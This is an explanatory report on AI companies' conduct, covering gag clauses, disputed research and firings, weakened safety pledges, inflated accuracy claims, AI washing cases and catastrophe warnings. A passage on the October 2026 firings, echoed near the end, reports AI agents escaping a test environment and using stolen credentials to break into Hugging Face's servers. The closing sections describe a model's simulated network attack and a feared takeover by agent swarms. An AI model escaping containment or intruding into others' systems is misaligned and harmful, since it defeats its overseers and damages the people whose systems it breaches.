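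Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by executives including Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise in return. It also said it was removing such clauses from its standard exit papers.

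An ordinary confidentiality agreement would already have protected OpenAI's trade secrets. The additional non-disparagement clause covered criticism of any kind, including true criticism based on public facts, so the need to protect secrets can't justify it. Because the agreement was secret, it was also hard to tell whether former employees who said nothing had no complaint or had signed it.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. It has since publicly promised that no such clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists. The wording still allows a clause against other criticism, such as a complaint that the sales team exaggerates. Whistleblower law may protect some complaints regardless of what a contract says, but it doesn't give an employee the right to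 have a finding published.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to WIRED, he told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

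OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesman told WIRED that the team did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause, and that the company had widened the range of subjects it studied. WIRED also described an internal memo in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also build solutions.

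Kwon's position is a reasonable statement of priorities, but it could have the effect that Cunningham described. If researchers may publish bad news only when the company has a remedy to offer, a finding about job losses may wait for years while one about productivity is published at once. WIRED relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not released a list of the studies the team completed and what became of them. The public evidence therefore shows a serious disagreement among informed people, but not how often, if ever, OpenAI suppressed research. OpenAI had not stopped publishing economic research altogether, since three months earlier it had released a large study of how people use ChatGPT, with Cunningham among the authors.

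### The firings of October 2026

A later dispute was about what staff may tell outside investigators. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

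OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons or connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

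The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and partly from one another. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that IT had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

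Korbak, Wang and Balesni all denied leaking to the press. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that "employees are now unclear on where they stand". They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments.

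Each side has an interest in its own version, and neither has released the records that could settle the matter, such as the written rules, the messages to METR, and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who handled information in the same way. A company is entitled to dismiss people who misuse confidential material, and it may have privacy reasons for withholding the details. But the researchers' worry about a chilling effect could be justified even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues who don't know which act broke the rules may share less with outside investigators than they are allowed to, and the investigators' reports would then contain less.

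### Promises that depend on competitors

Competition can also change a statement a company has already published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In practice this meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. The February 2026 version removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

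Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead so fast.

If five labs each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 9.6%. If one lab stops, the risk falls only to about 7.8%, and that lab loses its customers. Each lab can therefore argue correctly that most of the danger would remain if it stopped. If all five act on this argument, none of them stops, even though stopping together would remove the danger entirely.

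Critics objected mainly to the loss of a fixed limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still credited Anthropic with honesty, because breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently later. Other critics recalled that Anthropic employees had told them to treat the policy as an explicit commitment. Anthropic also wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before facing that situation.

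Seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first overall, with a C+. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

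Some companies state in advance how a rival's behaviour could change their safety rules. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar exception in a footnote, so its old commitment was never absolute.

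Anthropic's current clauses instead list the competitive situations in which the company must be stricter. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments, it promises to delay until it at least matches their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when the commercial pressure to continue is likely to be greatest. If Anthropic then relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same dangers anyway, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, and the company must explain how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Outsiders know even less about rivals' unreleased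 models, so they would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken either promise.

Nine months after removing the commitment, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also disclosed a training delay.

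In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to AI development but argued for a slower pace. He called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also described an opposite pressure. He wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that when they told the companies they had turned down, those companies became more interested in it. Amodei offers this as his own experience, without figures. If he is right, a promise about safety helps a company hire as soon as it is published, while the drawback comes later, when keeping the promise means delaying a product. Anthropic can end the current pause without breaking such a promise, because Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it still hopes to formalise.

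## How sales claims understate everyday failures

A company can hide how often its product fails even if every number in its advertisement comes from a real test. It chooses the test questions, decides what counts as an error and picks which result goes in the headline, and the headline is often all a buyer sees.

The hypothetical startup could raise its advertised accuracy from 96% to 98% without improving its agent, by testing it on a larger share of delivery questions. The agent is wrong on 1% of questions about deliveries and 11% of questions about refunds, so if nine out of ten test questions concern deliveries, the error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. A shop whose customers ask mostly about refunds would still get a wrong answer nearly one time in ten.

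### Easy tests and undefined errors

Workado also advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate on all types of text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the model behind the tool could classify only academic writing accurately, whereas customers submitted marketing copy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) reports that the model recognised about 53% of non-academic text written by AI, little better than a coin toss. That figure doesn't show how often the tool mistook human writing for AI text.

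Workado settled in 2025 without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop, and paid no penalty, according to the law firm Benesch. The company must now post its evidence on its website whenever it claims that such a product works. It also had to send customers a letter that included the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

Even with a fair set of questions, the error rate depends on what the company counts. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight experimental systems that look up legal texts before answering. One of them, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 149 questions about European data-protection law. In 36.2% of its answers, at least one claim lacked support in the evidence or contradicted it. Only 5.3% of answers contained an outright contradiction. When the researchers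 counted individual claims instead of whole answers, the two rates were 5.6% and 1.5%. A vendor of this system could therefore advertise an error rate of 1.5% or admit to one of 36%, and both figures would describe the same answers. (The measurements are rough. For some other systems, the count of contradictions came out higher than the count that should have included them.)

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. To interpret that number, a hospital would need to know which errors Pieces called severe and how many summaries it had checked. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

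The Texas Attorney General concluded that Pieces Technologies' metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The company settled in September 2024 and accepted stricter rules for its marketing. It paid nothing and denied misrepresenting its hallucination rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The law firm Manatt describes the agreement as the first settlement by a state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software.

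### When most warnings are wrong

An accuracy figure can mislead badly when a tool looks for something rare. Suppose the startup adds a feature that warns shops about fraudulent refund requests (all numbers are invented). A shop receives 10,000 requests a month, 50 of them fraudulent. The tool correctly classifies 98% of the fraudulent requests and 98% of the honest ones, so the claim "98% accurate" is true for each group and overall.

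Suppose a company advertises a fraud detector as 98% accurate, and a buyer uses it to check 10,000 customer requests, 50 of them fraudulent. The detector catches 49 of the 50, but it also flags 2% of the 9,950 honest requests, which is 199 customers. Only 49 of its 248 warnings, or about 20%, are right. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate, even though it would catch no fraud.

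In general, if a share p of cases have the condition, the tool catches a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of warnings that are right = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The startup could test the tool on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest requests and truthfully report that 98% of its warnings were right. But the shop needs to know how many honest customers the tool will flag for each fraud it catches. Because only 0.5% of the shop's requests are fraudulent, that number is about four. For even half of the warnings at the shop to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.5%.

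Even an accurate weapons scanner in a school can raise mostly false alarms, because very few people who walk through it are armed. An FTC order against Evolv, which makes such scanners, bars unsupported claims about weapons detection and false-alarm rates, according to the trade site Everything-PR. The order also gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

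### Demonstrations and disclaimers

A demonstration usually shows one attempt, and viewers don't know how many others the company recorded. If an agent completes a task only 30% of the time, a company that films five attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). The video of that success would look the same as one of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

The National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body that reviews advertising, has criticised AI demonstrations that imply performance the product can't consistently deliver. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) lists two other recurring complaints from the same body, that companies advertise features they haven't released and that they base productivity claims on users' impressions instead of measurements.

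Disclaimers tend to reach buyers late. A purchasing manager sees the headline claim while comparing products but sees the disclaimer when the contract arrives, usually after rejecting the other vendors. The employees who use the tool may never see the contract. When something goes wrong, the vendor can point to the disclaimer, even though it didn't help those employees decide which answers to check.

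### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In 2023, after courts had caught lawyers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, both launched AI tools and presented them as safer. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a legal database and then gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer.

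LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". None of the companies published evidence for these claims, and they used "hallucination" to mean different things. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only invented cases or statutes, while another defined hallucinations as plausible answers that are completely false.

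Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools at Stanford. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they couldn't drop the ones the tools answered well. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar-exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer should correct.

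The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it refused the question or gave no sources for its main points. A grader who hadn't seen the original grades gave the same grade on 85% of a sample of 48. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and leaves out incomplete answers.

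| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without a database. But much of the two Thomson Reuters tools' advantage came from answering fewer questions. When they did answer, they weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

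Many of the errors involved real sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case decided in an opinion by another judge. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrowest sense. Westlaw's tool gave an answer in which a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

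Thomson Reuters disputed the first version of the study, which had tested only Ask Practical Law AI. According to LawSites (2024), the company said that this product was not meant for such questions and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". The company had refused the researchers' three requests for access to that tool. It granted access after the criticism, and the researchers found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

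Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. This figure and the Stanford results could both be correct, because the Stanford questions were deliberately hard and the researchers didn't present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. Thomson Reuters knows what its customers ask, but outsiders can't check the 90% figure without seeing the questions and answers. Even at that rate, about one answer in ten would contain a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that "we avoid" hallucinations.

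LexisNexis used the Stanford study to advertise its tool. In its announcement, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), the company boasted that the tool was more than three times as accurate as the Thomson Reuters product, which was unsuited to the task. When it released a new version, LexisNexis also explained that "our promise is not perfection", but only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations.

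These rates describe products from the spring of 2024. The journal version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) repeats them, but LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since launched newer tools, Protégé and CoCounsel Legal. In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI tested four other products on 200 questions, mostly from large law firms. Its *VLAIR* (2025) found accuracy of 78% to 81% for three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and 80% for ChatGPT. Overall scores, which also covered sources and presentation, were 74% to 78% for the products and 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The results show that a tool with a substantial error rate may still do better than the people it assists, though they can't show how much the technology had improved because the questions differed from Stanford's.

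The market leaders were missing from these results. At least one large vendor took part and then kept its scores private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI's terms allow vendors to withdraw before publication. Some companies complained that the three months between testing and publication made the scores outdated, but the vendors that stayed in faced the same delay.

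### Blaming the human in the loop

Vendors often describe their products as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. Thomson Reuters tells lawyers to use AI-Assisted Research to speed up thorough research, not to replace it. This advice is sensible, but it leaves lawyers with a choice that Magesh and colleagues describe as difficult. Checking every statement uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, but skipping the checks may breach their professional duties.

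A member of Steven Howe's staff had CoCounsel draft an appeal brief for a client convicted of drug offences. Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with 40 years' experience, then worked on the draft for six hours but did not check it carefully enough. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also misrepresented what the court had decided in two earlier cases. In one, the court had upheld a sentencing enhancement that the brief described as reversed.

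In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Every source he cited was real, but the court said this did not absolve him. It also warned lawyers to learn how AI tools fail, including those from "trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford study.

Howe accepted full responsibility, and lawyers' duties to the court would have required him to check the brief whatever a vendor had told him. But the opinion did not cover how Thomson Reuters had marketed the product. The ruling penalized only the user, and the client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

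Human review works best when reviewers know which errors to expect. A lawyer who has heard only about invented cases may stop checking once a cited case turns up in the database. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether the source supports the statement under the applicable law, because even a real case may not. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited cases that "do not stand for the principles" attributed to them.

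### AI washing, from untested claims to fraud

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about what a company's AI does or whether the company uses AI at all. Cases range from products that worked less well than advertised to products that didn't exist.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and employed no lawyers to check its output. In September 2024, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

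The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, brought its first AI-washing cases against two investment advisers. Delphia claimed that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments, but it had not built that capability. Global Predictions falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms settled in March 2024 for a combined $400,000, according to the website State of AI.

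Other companies concealed how much work people were doing. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for taking restaurant orders, because most orders needed human help. Presto paid no fine. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand.

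The FTC has continued to bring and settle such cases in 2026. Growth Cave, which settled in January, had promoted "AI software" as part of a business-opportunity scheme that the agency said cost consumers nearly $50 million. In *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper took the settlement as a sign that the agency was still focused on AI marketing.

Air AI sold small businesses an AI agent that it said could replace their staff. DLA Piper (2025) thought the case against the company might be the first consumer-protection case about claims that a product is an AI agent or that it can replace staff. The settlement set a judgment of $18 million, but CFO Dive reported that the company and its operators will pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total, because they couldn't pay the full amount.

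The FTC also acted against CMG Media, the parent of Cox Media Group, and two partners. They had offered businesses a tool that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their devices to target advertisements. The agency alleged that the technology didn't exist and that the firms were really selling email lists, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which put the proposed payment at $930,000. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the proposed orders would forbid the companies from misrepresenting how they collect voice data.

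These cases aren't a representative sample of AI marketing. By DLA Piper's count, Air AI was the FTC's twelfth AI-washing case since 2024, and seven of the twelve involved business opportunities or coaching. Proving that a product doesn't exist is easier than proving that its error rate is 10% instead of 2%. The cases are therefore better evidence of outright deception than of the smaller exaggerations that ordinary customers are likely to meet.

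### Pressures specific to startups

A startup usually runs on investors' money that will run out within a year or two, so it may need sales before it can afford good evidence. Penalties often come too late to deter overstated claims. The FTC based part of its complaint against Workado on statements that were on the company's website in October 2023, but it didn't announce the case until April 2025. A startup with a year's money left in 2023 would have raised more or closed by then. If it closed, it would have little left to pay a fine, as the Air AI settlement shows.

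Large companies can also survive bad news about one product because they sell others. Thomson Reuters could lose every sale of an AI research tool and still sell access to Westlaw's database. A company with a single product could put its whole business at risk by publishing a high error rate.

Testing is expensive, too. Suppose two lawyers grade every answer, and each takes 15 minutes and charges $200 an hour (these figures are also invented). Grading 200 answers would cost $20,000. If 10% of the answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, so the startup couldn't tell whether its true error rate was nearer 6% or 14%. Testing 5,000 answers would reduce the margin to less than one point but cost $500,000. The startup might have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the underlying model.

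Because it depends on a supplier, the startup may also not know what it is selling. Workado did not create, train or fine-tune the model in its detector, according to the FTC complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*. It also hadn't tested the model on the kinds of text its customers submitted. The company told customers that the model was trained on blogs and Wikipedia, when it was trained on summaries of scholarly articles. Better documentation from the supplier might have prevented that mistake, but it couldn't have replaced a test on marketing copy. The hypothetical startup likewise can't learn from a supplier's model card how often its agent misreads a particular shop's refund policy. Fleischaker notes that the FTC has also charged vendors that gave resellers deceptive sales material to pass on.

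Startups sometimes have a stronger motive than established firms to let outsiders test them. In the Vals AI study, three young legal companies published their scores while the best-known vendors stayed out. A respectable result brings attention to an unknown company, but a market leader gains little from a good score and could be embarrassed by finishing one point behind a newcomer. Artificial Lawyer suggested this was one reason for the absences. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also made their sweeping promises about hallucinations even though neither was short of money or staff, as a startup might be.

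### The defence that buyers expect exaggeration

Most adults discount the praise they read in advertisements, and courts generally treat vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer would take literally. On this view, a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" understands it to mean "better than ChatGPT", and policing every slogan would mostly create more legal work.

Some evidence supports the defence that sales slogans don't mislead customers. Thomson Reuters said that customers who tried AI-Assisted Research before its release were very enthusiastic even when they found inaccuracies. These customers had seen the errors, so the slogans probably hadn't misled them. But they could check the answers against sources they knew how to read, while a hospital can't easily check for an error that supposedly occurs once in 100,000 summaries.

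Discounting also works badly with numbers. If buyers take ten points off every accuracy claim, they read Workado's 98% as 88%, still far above the 53% that the FTC reported. They read a competitor's honest 90% as 80%, so the competitor looks worse than Workado. When buyers discount every company equally, an honest one has to exaggerate to be judged accurately. The defence fails completely for Nate and CMG, if the allegations are true, because ordinary discounting wouldn't lead buyers to expect that an automated product was a call centre or that a listening device was an email list.

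It can also be hard to tell puffery from a factual claim. Investors sued General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes how the court treated two phrases that Cruise had used interchangeably. The court dismissed the complaint about "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the complaint about "Level 4" autonomy proceed because an engineering standard defines that term and the court could compare the cars with that definition.

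Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements because it is harder to measure against a standard. That is reasonable legal advice, but companies that follow it will give buyers less information. If the hypothetical startup replaced "98% accurate" with "answers your customers can trust", it would reduce its legal risk, but a shop owner would have no figure to question.

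## Whether warnings of catastrophe also work as promotion

Leaders of frontier labs have warned for years that AI could kill enormous numbers of people. These warnings sound like admissions, but they may also raise the value of the labs' products. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and a lab's investors and largest customers are paying for that power. For example, a model that can break into a bank's computers can probably also help the bank find security flaws in its own software.

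### The case that danger sells

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but presents them as bad news. He was mainly criticising academics and journalists. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's mockery of Meta's "mind-control ray", the overblown claim to investors that Meta can make people buy almost anything. A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds repeats the claim Meta makes to investors.

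AI companies and their executives issue many of the warnings of catastrophe themselves. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) considers this radically new. When scientists linked cigarettes to disease in the 1950s, tobacco executives asked for more research. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents.

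Kayser-Bril argues that warnings of extinction helped AI companies in 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. The warnings, in this account, made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken the Act.

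The sequence fits the theory, but Kayser-Bril infers the motive from the outcome. The final Act also gave developers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties because of "systemic risk", which would be an odd result if the warnings were a diversion. The contrast with nuclear power may also have a simpler explanation. People who buy electricity gain nothing from a reactor's ability to melt down, whereas an AI system's benefits and dangers often come from the same ability.

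In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real but argues that a warning about them can still be an advertisement, "intentional or not". Companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations need investors to believe that they are building the most powerful technology in history. Serazio reasons that an AI capable of ending civilisation could surely handle routine office work too.

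This version is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to lie. It is also harder to test, since any alarming statement counts as advertising whatever the speaker intended. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, which are ordinary selling points. If warnings of danger help sell AI, they probably persuade investors, governments and large firms more than people choosing a chatbot.

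The timing of some warnings supports the theory. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within a fortnight both companies had warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet, offered free tools to developers and filed confidentially for a share offering. Anthropic said in its warning that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, according to Semafor. That figure is evidence that AI has begun to help build its successors, and it would also work as advertising for Claude. But labs now release products so often that almost any warning would come close to a launch.

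### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already released their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

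Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, and newspapers did describe the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI was a non-profit without a product at the time, so it lost no sales by waiting. It created a for-profit arm a month after announcing the delay, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. The lack of misuse doesn't prove the caution was insincere, because people take sensible precautions against many things that never happen. Later models did make machine-written spam and fake articles common. The episode is weak evidence about motives mainly because OpenAI gave up so little by delaying that a company seeking publicity could have done the same as a worried one.

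### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could exploit software flaws as well as find them, to selected organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In June it released a version without the cybersecurity capabilities, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

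The partners were also the customers an AI company would most like to have, and the free usage resembled a trial offer. TechCrunch suggested in April that Anthropic might also be keeping the model from the public to make it harder for competitors to copy by training on its answers. Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people about a bomb and then selling them a shelter. Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which soon limited its own cybersecurity model to vetted users.

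AISLE, a security company with a competing product, questioned how special Mythos was. It gave small, freely available models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found flaws, and they detected many of the same problems. This is easier than searching an entire program without knowing where to look. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the test doesn't show that Mythos could successfully attack a well-defended company.

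Later criticism concerned Glasswing's results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. This may show how slowly maintainers can work through thousands of reports. But the discoveries made Anthropic's model look impressive immediately, and the public benefits only once someone fixes the flaws.

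The Institute's test makes it hard to dismiss the Mythos warning as empty. It also gave Anthropic independent confirmation of an impressive capability, as one would expect from Serazio's argument.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, announced on September 8 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a "marketing stunt". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes that suspicion to sceptics who think such talk makes AI products seem all-powerful.

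The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). A marketing department would probably not approve a statement that the company had no plan.

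Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic two months before his shares would have become his, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could in theory profit if alarming statements raised the value of every lab. But someone motivated by money would have waited two months before posting the same thing. His interview was milder than his posts. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

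The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence about why his former employer issues warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on September 12 he published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cited the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most warnings about AI, this one gives a timeframe, so readers will know by September 2027 whether AI has become as capable as he feared.

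Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman wrote that weekend that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

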